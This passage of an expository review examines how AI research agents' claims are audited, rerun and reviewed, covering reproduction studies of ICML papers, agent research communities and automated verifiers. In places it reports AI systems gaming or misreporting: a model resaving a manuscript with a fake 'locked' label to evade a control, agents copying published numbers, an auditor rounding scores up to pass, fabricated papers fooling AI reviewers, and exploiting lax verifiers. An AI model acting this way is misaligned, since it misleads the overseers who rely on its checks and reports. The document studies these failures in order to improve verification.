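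This format is the most tested of the four discussed here. Agents answered 93.7 per cent of 450 questions correctly using the artifacts and 72.4 per cent using conventional materials, usually the paper and its code. The comparison favours the artifacts because Liu and colleagues built them partly from expert checklists and logs that agents using the conventional materials did not have. On 230 questions answerable from the published papers, the scores were closer, at 96.7 and 89.8 per cent. Agents also reproduced somewhat more results using the artifacts.

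Liu and colleagues then planted 115 errors in 23 artifacts to test an automated auditor. It found 95 of them, including all 23 claims that cited a non-existent experiment, but only 5 of the 23 experiments that pointed to a non-existent claim. In 17 artifacts, it rounded its average score up just enough to meet the threshold for acceptance. The auditor checks whether the parts of a record are consistent but doesn't run any code, so it could easily pass the false 4 points, since the code, results and claim all agree. Links between different artifacts, which would let a withdrawal in one project reach another, are still future work.

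A record can also go wrong when someone edits a claim after its approval. In *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a falsifiable publication record that ties each approval to one exact version. Before publication, the version must pass six checks on its evidence, analyses, disclosure of measurements, human approval, the match between the record and what readers see, and its later history. Strong evidence can't make up for a missing approval, and a change in meaning requires a new permit. If someone removed the caveat from "4 points, overlap unchecked", the old approval would no longer apply.

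Tiltack and colleagues tested the rules in simplified computer models. The tests covered 110,764 permitted states, and 76 deliberately unsafe set-ups failed as expected. This is evidence that the rules are consistent within those models. The rules have not yet been tried in real publishing, and no independent group has run conformance tests. The rules also do not determine whether a claim is true, so a false claim could still be approved.

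*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a working system for re-verifiable workflows. Agents must commit to the conditions for answering a question before they begin, and a chain of digital fingerprints makes later changes to the files visible. The team built these controls after seeing agents evade weaker ones. In one project, the software would not lock a manuscript, so the model resaved the file with a label marking it as locked.

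*Research-Native by Construction* describes a system that keeps evidence permanently but recalculates judgements instead of storing them. In principle, this design suits the withdrawal of evidence, because a judgement should change once its evidence is gone. The paper illustrates the design with two completed projects, one of which refuted its starting hypothesis, but reports no benchmark or comparison with other systems.

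Traxia, a proposed publishing platform for agents, is at an earlier stage. Dogah (2026), in *Traxia*, specifies a signed record that contains claims with confidence ranges, the steps of reasoning and the earlier records it relies on. Parts of this exist as a prototype, the peer-review and contradiction-detection systems are in development, and the paper reports no empirical results. Each record receives a score between 0 and 1:

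score = 0.4 × confidence + 0.35 × replication + 0.25 × completeness of reasoning

Replication is the weighted share of successful attempts, or 0.5 if nobody has tried. Attempts that follow the original method more closely carry more weight, so a rerun that repeats the original's flaw could count more than a test that exposes it. With a confidence of 0.9 and complete reasoning, the false 4 points would start with a score of 0.79. Suppose the platform then accepted a rerun on the leaked data as a successful replication with a weight of 1, and the fresh test as a failed one with a weight of 0.5. The replication term would be 0.67 and the score would rise to 0.84, although the only informative test had failed.

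Dogah's formula also has no term for the credibility of the earlier records that a new record relies on. A plan based on the 4 points would keep its score even if the original claim were discredited, and a reader would have to follow the links to find out why the plan was no longer sound.

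## Studies that rerun code and data to test published claims

Storing code and data alongside a claim helps only if someone later runs them, and peer reviewers rarely have time. In 2026, two projects had AI agents do it for papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One covered 2,226 papers and the other 168, and in both the agents failed to reproduce many of the claims. But an attempt can fail even when the paper has no error, because a file is missing, the experiment needs too much computation, or the agent makes a mistake.

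### A ladder of tests

Reading a paper is the cheapest way to test it, and the other methods form a rough ladder above that.

| Test | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | A percentage that contradicts the paper's own table | A bug in the code |
| Matching reported numbers to logs | A result attached to the wrong experiment | The best run picked from many |
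| Rerunning the code | A number that the released code does not produce | Test questions in the training data |
| Rewriting the code from the description | A step that the original code does differently from the paper | A faulty dataset that both programs use |
| Testing on new data | A gain that exists only on the old test | A wrong explanation of a real gain |
| Checking a formal proof | A step that does not follow | A formal statement that differs from what the author meant |

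The false 4 points from the leaked test would go undetected through all of these checks until someone tried new questions. A finding can pass a check that takes more work and still fail an easier one, since it can hold on new data even if the original code has a bug. Formal proof applies only to claims that someone can state as a theorem.

### Reading papers and their code

Language models can now check papers for errors in bulk. Stanford University researchers applied such a tool to papers from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the tool found an average of 3.8 objective errors per paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, including mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures. These averages include any false alarms, and longer papers would also raise them.

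Comparing a paper's text with its code goes further, even without rerunning the full experiments. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a system called AuditOwl to check 100 randomly chosen papers. It retrieved code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or mismatches between the paper's description and what the code did. AuditOwl found the code behind every result it traced for only 8 per cent of the papers.

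Eleven researchers judged 120 of the discrepancies and rejected only two as incorrect, though they considered another ten trivial. Their ratings don't measure how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed. A discrepancy also doesn't show whether the text or the code is right, or whether correcting it would change the result. Running the code can show that. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that running code exposed flaws that text-only review missed at a journal set up by AI agents.

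### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

Suppose a research agent tests two methods, and its logs record 81.2 per cent accuracy for method A and 84.7 per cent for method B, but its paper reports 84.7 per cent for method A. A program that checks for invented numbers by searching the agent's files would find 84.7 and accept the claim.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that such misattributed numbers are common. They studied *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. A language-model judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. It almost never flagged overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code, and mostly flagged mismatches between a paper and the work behind it.

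The researchers then examined 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files, but the files did not show that they came from the experiment, measure or run that the paper named. A check that only searched the files for each number accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers.

Such a search can also match invented numbers by chance. If an agent's files hold 5,000 results spread randomly over the 1,000 values from 0.0 to 99.9, an invented figure in that range has a 99 per cent chance of matching at least one of them. Some of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues classed as misattributed may therefore have been invented.

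Their own checker does more than match numbers. It also scores whether the words around a number identify the right result, and compares the claim with nearby decoy values to see how easily a wrong number would have matched. Human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 claims it certified came from the right source. But it certified only 23 per cent of the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too (57 per cent in one sample and 72 per cent in another). Treating uncertified numbers as false would therefore reject more sound claims than unsound ones. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the sound claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

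The share of papers that pass the integrity check also depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, a different model with different software passed twice as many as the official judge did.

Even a correctly traced number can mislead. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and said little or nothing about the selection. Each number came from the correct run, but correcting for the selection removed most of the improvement.

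### The Hugging Face project

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, worked with the discussion site alphaXiv to organise the larger rerun of ICML papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents for 19 days and published 6,816 logbooks of their attempts. The logbooks covered 2,226 papers, from which the project had extracted 35,908 claims.

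Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 applicants. That comes to $15,000, or less than $7 per paper, although participants could also spend their own money. An automated judge read the participants' logbooks and decided which claims they had verified. Participants chose which papers to test, so the results may not be typical of the conference.

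The judge found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers, and 266 papers (12 per cent) reproduced fully. In 23 per cent, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Many of the inconclusive cases were due to missing material or to tests on a much smaller scale than the original.

The logbooks vary widely in what they tested. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, a participant's agent gave a model ten mathematics problems and found that extra attempts solved no problem that the first attempt had missed. The agent called this a faithful proxy for the claims of many papers on language models and estimated that it had earned two points for "toy-scale" tests. But the test required no training or access to the model's internals, so it could not confirm or refute a claim that a new training method works.

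*Falsification logbook* declared all six claims of one paper false, but its agent ran no models and only compared the claims with the paper's own tables. For example, the paper reported a drop of 45 per cent, while the agent calculated 35 per cent. If the agent's arithmetic is right, the paper misstated its results, but the experiments may still be sound.

The finding that 23 per cent of papers had a disputed claim needs similar care. The project extracted an average of 16 claims per paper. If agents tested all of them and wrongly rejected 1.6 per cent of sound claims at random, 23 per cent of papers would have a disputed claim even if no paper contained an error. More than one team tested many of the papers, which makes false alarms more likely.

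Abid reports that later review showed some of the falsifications to be the agents' own errors. In one case, the organisers withdrew a verdict because the agent had compared running times in different units. The project's totals do not separate the agents' mistakes from faults in the papers. Other findings held up, including a flawed theorem about robustness and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens (filler that makes inputs the same length). Several authors confirmed the problems and began to correct their papers.

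### The SAI Labs study

SAI Labs, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, took as its sample all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for oral presentation from 23,918 submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the company's agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper. They completed 105 reruns.

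The usual summary covers the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that the agents reproduced more than 40 per cent of a paper's claims for 34 of these papers and more than 80 per cent for only eight. 机器之心 gives the same counts, but out of all 105 reruns. The share of papers above 80 per cent is therefore about 9 per cent if 程 is right and 8 per cent if 机器之心 is.

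The other 58 papers fell short of a threshold of 40 per cent, but the agents had not managed to test every claim, so 程 goes too far in describing these papers as impossible to reproduce. The agents reproduced 28 to 30 per cent of the claims in the median paper. When SAI left out experiments that the agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42 and 50 per cent. Limits on the testing therefore explain a good part of the shortfall, and the rest reflects both faults in the papers and mistakes by the agents.

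Cost was one of those limits. SAI estimated that a full rerun of the median paper would cost about $8,900 at Google Cloud's public prices. The estimate was more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and almost $2.2 million for one of them. These costs also help explain why so many participants in the Hugging Face project ran only small tests.

Some failures were clearly not the agents' fault. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31 per cent. Another paper contained a table of scores from a judge model, but its code included neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores.

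Of the 168 papers, 64 have no public code and so cannot fail in these ways. A ranking based only on detected failures would therefore favour authors who publish less code.

### When authors can answer the auditor

Authors often know why a rerun failed. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit at the STAI-X 2026 conference in which authors had two chances to explain. The conference would not publish accepted papers until their authors had resolved any problems.

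Before the audit, authors filled in a checklist for every table and figure of results, stating which command produced it, how long the command took and which parts nobody could reproduce from the submitted files. An agent then spent up to 30 minutes auditing each result. Another agent checked its findings and decided whether the authors needed to act. Human reviewers had to approve each request before it was sent to the authors.

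The audit covered 133 results from 36 papers. The code produced output for 48 results and failed for the other 85. Only 17 of the failures led to a request. In the other cases, the agent judged that the authors had nothing to fix, for instance because they had said the data were private or the experiment took too long. Three of the successful runs also led to requests because their output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

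Counting failed runs would have given a failure rate of 64 per cent, but the authors had something to fix or explain in 15 per cent of the results. The true share could be higher than 15 per cent, because limits on time or computing kept the agents from fully checking about half the results.

All ten teams that received requests changed their code. In some cases they supplied missing scripts, and in others they explained what the files were meant to reproduce. The agent then checked the replies and recommended closing 15 of the 20 requests. In nine of those, the code now ran. In the other six, the teams had supplied the missing code, but the agent could not reproduce the full result.

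Human reviewers closed two more requests without asking the authors anything further. In one, the agent had reported a calculation as missing, but it was elsewhere in the code. In the other, a reviewer accepted a figure redrawn from the authors' timing measurements, although nobody had repeated all of them. Further explanations from authors settled the last three requests. The replies resolved every objection, but some results had still not been reproduced.

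The STAI-X authors responded far more readily than the agents in Yang and colleagues' chain, which usually kept their wrong answers. The authors could not publish until reviewers were satisfied, and each request concerned a specific problem they could fix.

Dong and colleagues also tested what the checklists contributed. They audited 39 results from the ten papers six times, three with the authors' answers and three with a blank form. The agent asked for action in 58 per cent of assessments with the answers and 72 per cent without them. Some of the extra requests were probably unnecessary, because the authors had already explained the limitation.

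But an author's explanation can also hide an error. For one table, the checklist told the agent to assemble the values from saved results, and in all three audits the agent did only that. In one audit with a blank form, the agent traced the values to the program that had generated the data and found that the program used a different threshold from the one in the paper. It might be safer to search for errors without the authors' guidance first, then use their answers to decide which objections to keep.

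### Rewriting the analysis from its description

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, built a system that reimplements the analyses in social-science papers. The system first extracts a description of the methods from the paper. Agents then write new code from this description and the original data, without access to the paper, its results or its code. Finally, a program compares the new tables with the published ones cell by cell.

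The separation matters because an agent that has seen the answer may simply return it. Dong and colleagues mention an experiment, SocSci-Repro-Bench, in which agents with access to the paper sometimes copied its numbers when missing files made reproduction impossible. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues list shortcuts among the problems that accuracy scores don't show in CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce results from scientific code.

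If the new tables match the old ones, a coding error is an unlikely explanation for the result. A mismatch is harder to interpret. Suppose a paper says its authors "removed incomplete responses" from a survey of 2,000 people. They removed anyone who skipped more than half the questions, which left 1,840 people, but the agent removes anyone who skipped even one question, which leaves 1,612. The results may differ because the paper didn't define "incomplete", even if neither program has a bug. After the comparison, someone has to read the original code to find the cause.

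Agents can do such rewriting well on suitable papers. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent turn each computational claim into a target, and accepted its work only if its output files contained the evidence. A summary, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, reports that the agent matched all 158 targets in twelve runs. These runs covered only four papers, so they don't contradict the much lower success rates at ICML.

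The agent also divided the same paper into different targets from one run to the next, which affects any score based on a percentage of claims. If a paper makes three claims and one fails, the score is 67 per cent. If the agent splits the failed claim into six parts that all fail, the score drops to 25 per cent. This could partly explain the differences between the scores in the ICML studies.

### Testing on new data

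Replication with new data has overturned many results that careful readers had accepted. The New York Times (2026) reports that Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies in the early 2010s and matched the original results 39 per cent of the time. Nosek and a group of cancer biologists also repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells and reproduced fewer than half of the results.

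A replication can fail even when the original claim is true. If all 100 psychological effects had been real and each new study had a 90 per cent chance of detecting its effect, about ten studies would have failed by chance. In fact, 61 failed. Chance alone could explain that many only if the new studies were much less likely to detect real effects. Differences in participants or procedure could explain some of the remaining failures.

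In machine learning, agents can often generate new test cases with little effort, whereas they cannot recruit volunteers or grow cells without help. Abid's examples from ICML include counterexamples that appear only in long runs. Shorter experiments had missed them, and a rerun with the original settings would have too.

### What a formal proof settles

In mathematics, a program can check an argument completely if someone writes it in a formal language. Lean is the best-known such language for current research. An author, human or AI, writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, and the author has added no assumptions and left no gaps, the formal statement is true under the stated definitions, regardless of how capable the author was or how many reviewers agreed.

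The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. For example, mathematicians have long conjectured that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. A correct formal version is that for every number N there is such a pair above N. If an author leaves out "above N", the pair 3 and 5 satisfies the statement, and Lean will accept a very short proof that is valid but does not prove the conjecture.

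Definitions can cause the same problem. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another gives 0 when the true answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone writes "a − b = 0" to mean that a and b are equal, the statement also covers cases where a is smaller than b, such as 3 and 5. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it has not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI, 2026). Many come with Lean proofs. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI warns the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

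If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, anyone can rerun the kernel, and experts can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. This usually takes far less time than reading the whole proof, but it's not always easy. One manuscript claims to prove the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for a special class of objects called CM abelian varieties. Even stating this result formally requires many layers of definitions, and an error in any of them could change its meaning. Without a formal proof, experts have to check a manuscript's reasoning line by line.

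If one model writes both the manuscript and the formal statement, it may misunderstand the problem in the same way in both, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is correct. A mathematician could write a formal statement without seeing the model's version, then try to prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. If the attempt fails, the two statements may be different theorems.

A proof also doesn't show whether the software implements the mathematics correctly. Abid reports, among other problems at ICML, a paper that used one loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) in its theory and another in its code. Lean could have confirmed every theorem in such a paper without revealing that the experiments had tested something else.

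## Observations of communities of AI research agents

In the ICML reruns, the organisers set the task of testing published claims. But agents in a research community mostly decide for themselves which results to check, whom to criticise and which earlier work to build on, so a false claim can last because nobody tested it.

Agent alphaXiv, one of the largest such communities, ran for twelve weeks between August and November 2026. It was hosted by alphaXiv, the discussion site that also helped organise the ICML reruns. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents from 35 laboratories that shared a chat workspace and a preprint server, a public store for papers that have not passed peer review. The agents produced 936 studies with code and data, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. The organisers published their report, *A Society of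 AI Scientists*, on 19 November, and it has not yet passed peer review.

### What people chose and what agents chose

The laboratories chose the AI models, the research topics and the spending limits, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*. Within those limits, the agents chose their own hypotheses, experiments and analyses. Maier adds that the human operators set up the hardware but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers.

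About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. If authors and reviewers had been paired at random, both would have run on Claude in about 44 per cent of pairs. Most experiments trained or examined openly available language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could repeat them with modest computing resources. But a fault in one widely used test could mislead many studies at once.

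On average, each agent sent only about ten messages. The typical agent led one study from reading to finished paper, so most of what the community learned had to pass through the server and the chat rooms. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, or about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. This kind of ledger can help with the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, but not with results selectively reported from many runs.

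The equal numbers of agents and studies could mean that every agent finished a study, or that the count excludes agents that never published. If it excludes them, the archive shows how agents handled errors in the projects they finished, but not how many projects failed because of errors.

### Criticism and withdrawn claims

The agents criticised one another's experimental plans, exchanged programs and procedures, and repeated calculations after objections. Some also publicly withdrew their own claims. Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory to take part did so before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours of announcing a result. Times Higher Education quotes one withdrawal that began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE".

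These withdrawals changed the agents' claims, unlike the polite acknowledgements in Yang and colleagues' experiment. An agent that leads a single study has no career to protect, which may make it easier to admit a mistake. But the figures combine agents that found their own errors with agents that responded to a critic, so they don't show how much peer criticism contributed to the withdrawals.

The 32 corrections also can't be converted into a correction rate, because the total number of serious mistakes is unknown. If the 62 agents made 40, correcting 32 would be an excellent record, but if they made 400, more than nine in ten remained uncorrected. Researchers could estimate the total by having two checkers search the public archive separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second checker has found 12 of the first checker's 40, or 30 per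 cent. If its 30 errors are also 30 per cent of all errors, the total is about 100. This method assumes that the checkers find errors independently. Two copies of one model would probably find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, which would make the estimate too low.

The community also gave failed experiments and refuted hypotheses the same standing as positive results. This should reduce the temptation to hide failures, but Times Higher Education reports that agents often overstated their findings of no effect. Suppose an agent tests two models, one of them trained with new data, on separate samples of 100 questions, and both get about 75 per cent right. The margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points either way, so a true gain of 4 points could easily be missed. The agent could accurately record "no effect found in a small test". If it instead records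 "the new data do not help", others may abandon a useful method, as the researchers in Zollman's model sometimes do.

Withdrawing a headline claim is also easier than changing a project's direction. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that each had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents' own AI review tools raised many of the problems that human experts later raised. The agents added caveats to their existing findings and kept to unpromising directions, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. They knew that AI had written the papers they were judging and may have preferred their own approach, and two projects are a small sample. Still, the logs show that the agents had relevant criticism, time and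 money, and made little use of them.

### The Journal of Agent Research

In the final week of Agent alphaXiv, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, reviewers and editor. Its reviewers read the submitted code as well as the text, and reran experiments on the original data. They found flaws that AI reviewers given only the manuscript had missed. The editor kept a public log of its own mistakes, so readers can check the editing as well as the papers.

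Báo Mới reports that many conclusions changed after checks against code and data, but it is unclear whether these were the papers' conclusions or their critics'. If critics had often been wrong, running the code would also have protected sound papers from false objections. Whether better authors or better reviewers would help depends on whose conclusions changed.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises an audit by Luo and colleagues of hidden flaws in the methods of AI-written papers. Auditors gave the right verdict 53.7 per cent of the time when they had only the manuscript, and 81.5 per cent when they also had files from the research process. The cases were balanced between sound and flawed, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

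If only one paper in ten had a hidden flaw, even the better audit would probably flag more sound papers than flawed ones. An editor should therefore use it to choose experiments to rerun rather than to reject papers.

The journal opened too late to affect most of the 936 studies, so the quality of the whole collection is weak evidence about the journal's methods. The reviewers also worked from the authors' data, so their reruns would have confirmed the false 4 points in the leaked-test example.

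### The blind comparison with human preprints

The organisers compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people. Two AI models judged the papers without knowing who had written each one. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt, gives the average scores out of 10.

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human preprints |
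|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Fit between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents scored about 2 points higher than human authors on rigour and on the fit between claims and evidence, but less than half a point lower on novelty and significance.

The judges scored only the text, so the rigour scores measure how rigorous the experiments look on paper. Agents tend to describe every setting and add many caveats, which may explain part of their lead. The organisers also found that agents overlooked errors in their code when they reviewed only the text, and the judges could have missed such errors for the same reason. The *Journal of Agent Research* offers a way to test the scores, because its reviewers found bugs by running code. If the papers with those bugs had already received lower rigour scores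 before the bugs were found, the scores would contain some information about whether the experiments were sound.

Writing style remains visible when authors' names are hidden. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, so the judges here may have preferred writing that resembles their own. A general preference of this kind would not explain why the agents lost on novelty, but it could have made that loss smaller.

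The AI judges' novelty scores for human and agent papers differed by only 0.4 points out of 10, but Times Higher Education reports that the organisers found a much larger gap on another measure: 89 per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' papers. The AI judges may have given most papers similar marks for novelty.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) supports this explanation. It compared AI ratings of research ideas with 25,139 ratings by scientists and found that the AI ratings clustered a little above the middle of the scale. The AI judges were especially poor at predicting which of two ideas an expert would consider more novel. The study covered short proposals rather than finished papers, but the same clustering would hide large differences between papers.

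The agents also had fixed budgets and mostly studied small models, while the human authors chose their projects freely. The gap in novelty may partly reflect these conditions. Budgets alone probably do not explain it, because agents without human direction often chose small variations on existing tests and preferred to cite work from their own group. After the experiment, people still had to go through the papers to decide which results deserved attention.

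### Inheritance and review in Station

Station is a smaller community with a more controlled membership. Chung and Du introduced it in *The Station* (2025) as an environment where agents run experiments and publish papers without a central coordinator. They reported benchmark results, including a circle-packing problem on which the agents beat the previous best result of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives the agents the broader goal of making general contributions to science. No program can score such contributions directly, so a reviewer agent judges the papers the agents submit to a shared archive.

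Each run starts with six agents. One uses GPT-5.5, two use Claude Opus 4.8 and three use Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent can stay for at most 150 ticks, Station's unit of time. When it leaves, a new agent with the same model replaces it. This keeps the mix of models constant, so a change in the archive's quality during a run can't come from a change in that mix.

A new agent can start its own line of research or join a lineage, a series of agents that share a name and private notes and continue the same line of research. A departing agent can also write its successor's role description. The initial descriptions come from templates for different research styles, such as analytical, creative or empirical. The descriptions that agents write for their successors often contain more specific guidance on the task.

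Errors can reach a later agent through a published paper or through inherited notes. A paper has to pass review by the reviewer agent, and other lineages can read and criticise it. Private notes reach only the next member of the lineage, which runs on the same model and may find the same mistakes plausible. If each new member has a 20 per cent chance of testing an inherited assumption, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of the first five successors will test it. Each of them may have planned experiments around the assumption, so it could look well established by then.

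An advantage of lineages is that a line of research can continue after most other agents have lost interest, which may preserve the variety that is beneficial in Zollman's model.

The reviewer influences more than which papers are accepted. All agents receive the same description of what makes a paper publishable, and they can learn from each verdict what the reviewer tends to accept. If later agents build mostly on archived papers, frequent reuse may reflect the reviewer's choices. A researcher could test this by adding a random sample of rejected papers to the archive in some runs. If agents built on those papers as successfully as on accepted ones, the review would have done little except narrow the selection.

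### Human and AI reviewers at Agents4Science

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account of a virtual conference held in October 2025, where AI systems were the main authors and reviewers and people were co-authors and co-reviewers. The conference received 315 submissions. Three language models reviewed 253 of them, human experts reviewed 79, and the organisers accepted 48.

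Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I* reports that AI reviews determined which papers reached the human experts. About two in five of the papers that passed this stage, 31 in all, were then rejected. Some of these may have been acceptable papers turned down in favour of better ones, so the rejections do not show that the human experts thought the AI reviewers were wrong about all 31.

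Because the experts reviewed only the 79 papers with the highest AI scores, their verdicts can't be used to check whether the AI reviewers ranked good papers too low. Agreement between the two groups is also hard to measure. These 79 papers differ little in their AI scores, so the correlation between AI and human scores could be weak among them even if it were fairly strong overall. For example, if the correlation were 0.6 over all 253 papers, the expected correlation among these 79 would be only about 0.36. To compare the reviewers properly, the organisers would have had to send the experts some low-ranked papers as well.

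The organisers made all submissions and reviews public, so outsiders can examine individual disagreements. Most papers were computational, which should make their work easier to rerun. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney rejected the premise, arguing that science is a collective human activity. His objection would apply even if AI reviewers agreed perfectly with human ones.

### Writing for the reviewer

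One of the three papers that won an award at Agents4Science examined whether an agent can fool AI reviewers with bad papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites *BadScientist*, a study of this question by Jiang and colleagues in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of fabricated papers. That is the highest rate among several attempts at deception, and no real conference accepted the papers. Jiang and colleagues also found that reviewers often noticed signs of misconduct but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

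Agents can also produce unsound papers without intending to deceive. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports a test by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve experiments failed to run properly, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. It also cites evidence that rewording a paper without changing its content can change the score an AI reviewer gives it.

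Resubmission of reworded papers is a bigger problem in a community of agents than in a human one because agents can rewrite a paper with almost no effort. Suppose a reviewer accepts an unsound paper 20 per cent of the time and judges each version independently. An agent that submits five versions of the paper has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, even though the experiment hasn't changed. If the reviewer reruns the code instead, better wording won't change the output. The community could also limit resubmissions or show reviewers the earlier objections, so that agents have to address them in each new version.

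*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* treats peer review as a game in which authors and reviewers adapt to each other. Authors learn which features get papers accepted, and reviewers may respond by looking for new signs of quality. If all of these signs are in the text, papers can keep improving by the reviewers' standards while the research stays the same. This can happen even if an agent doesn't understand the reviewer, because it may copy the style of papers already in the archive, all of which the reviewer liked.

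### Mathematical problems with a verifier

In some workspaces, a program decides whether a result counts. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, 2026) introduces EinsteinArena, where agents work on open mathematical problems and verifiers judge their answers.

The kissing number problem shows how a verifier can judge a proposed answer. The problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, as six coins fit around a seventh. Nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions, but in 2025 AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

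A program can check such an arrangement using only a list of 593 points, none of them at the centre. It measures each point's distance from the centre and the distance between the points in each of the 175,528 pairs. If the smallest distance between any two points is at least as great as the largest distance from the centre, moving all the points to the same distance from the centre gives a valid arrangement. If the coordinates are whole numbers, the program can compare these distances without rounding errors.

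In this kind of workspace, a false record can't spread if the verifier is correct. Agents can therefore try to improve a stranger's leading answer without first repeating the stranger's work. But the verifier confirms only that 593 spheres fit. It gives no evidence that 594 wouldn't fit, and it doesn't test any explanation an agent attaches to its answer.

A carelessly written verifier can also reward a false answer. If it uses rounded numbers and permits an overlap of one part in a million, an agent can gain a tiny advantage by letting the spheres overlap by that much. Other agents may then copy the trick because it raises their scores. A peer who notices the overlap has found a fault in the verifier, so the organisers would have to change it and recheck all earlier answers rather than correct a single one.

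Agents can also converge on one approach. If most of them refine the leading arrangement, the best score may rise for a while and then stop, even though a completely different arrangement would be better. The better arrangement may score poorly until an agent has worked on it for a long time. A program that keeps only the highest score gives agents no reason to do that work, whereas a discussion board could preserve the idea.

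### Criticism before an experiment

A verifier is most useful when agents can submit many attempts using little computation. When each experiment takes hours, criticism can save computation by removing poor ideas before they are run. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a decentralised team of agents that uses this approach for long computational experiments. The agents criticise one another's proposals before running them and record the directions that failed. The system is designed to pursue several directions at once and to change course as results arrive, which Gao and colleagues consider difficult for systems with a single line of research or a central planner.

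The value of such criticism depends on how many good proposals it removes. Suppose agents make 100 proposals, 10 of which would work. Their critics reject 70 per cent of the bad proposals and 20 per cent of the good ones, which leaves 27 bad and 8 good. Testing these 35 proposals yields 8 improvements, whereas testing 35 of the original proposals at random would yield 3 or 4 on average. The criticism more than doubles the success rate of the experiments, but two proposals that would have worked are never tested.

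Nobody would notice the loss of those two ideas, because only accepted proposals produce results. The team could measure such losses by running a small random sample of rejected proposals. To find out whether criticism helps overall, researchers would have to compare the team with a version in which agents exchange results but not objections. Both versions would need the same total computation, including any used for criticism.

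A log of failures can discourage agents from trying good ideas that failed only because of a bug or an unsuitable setting. An entry such as "larger batches do not help" will discourage useful work more often than "batches of 512 did not help at this learning rate", because later agents can see from the second what remains untested.

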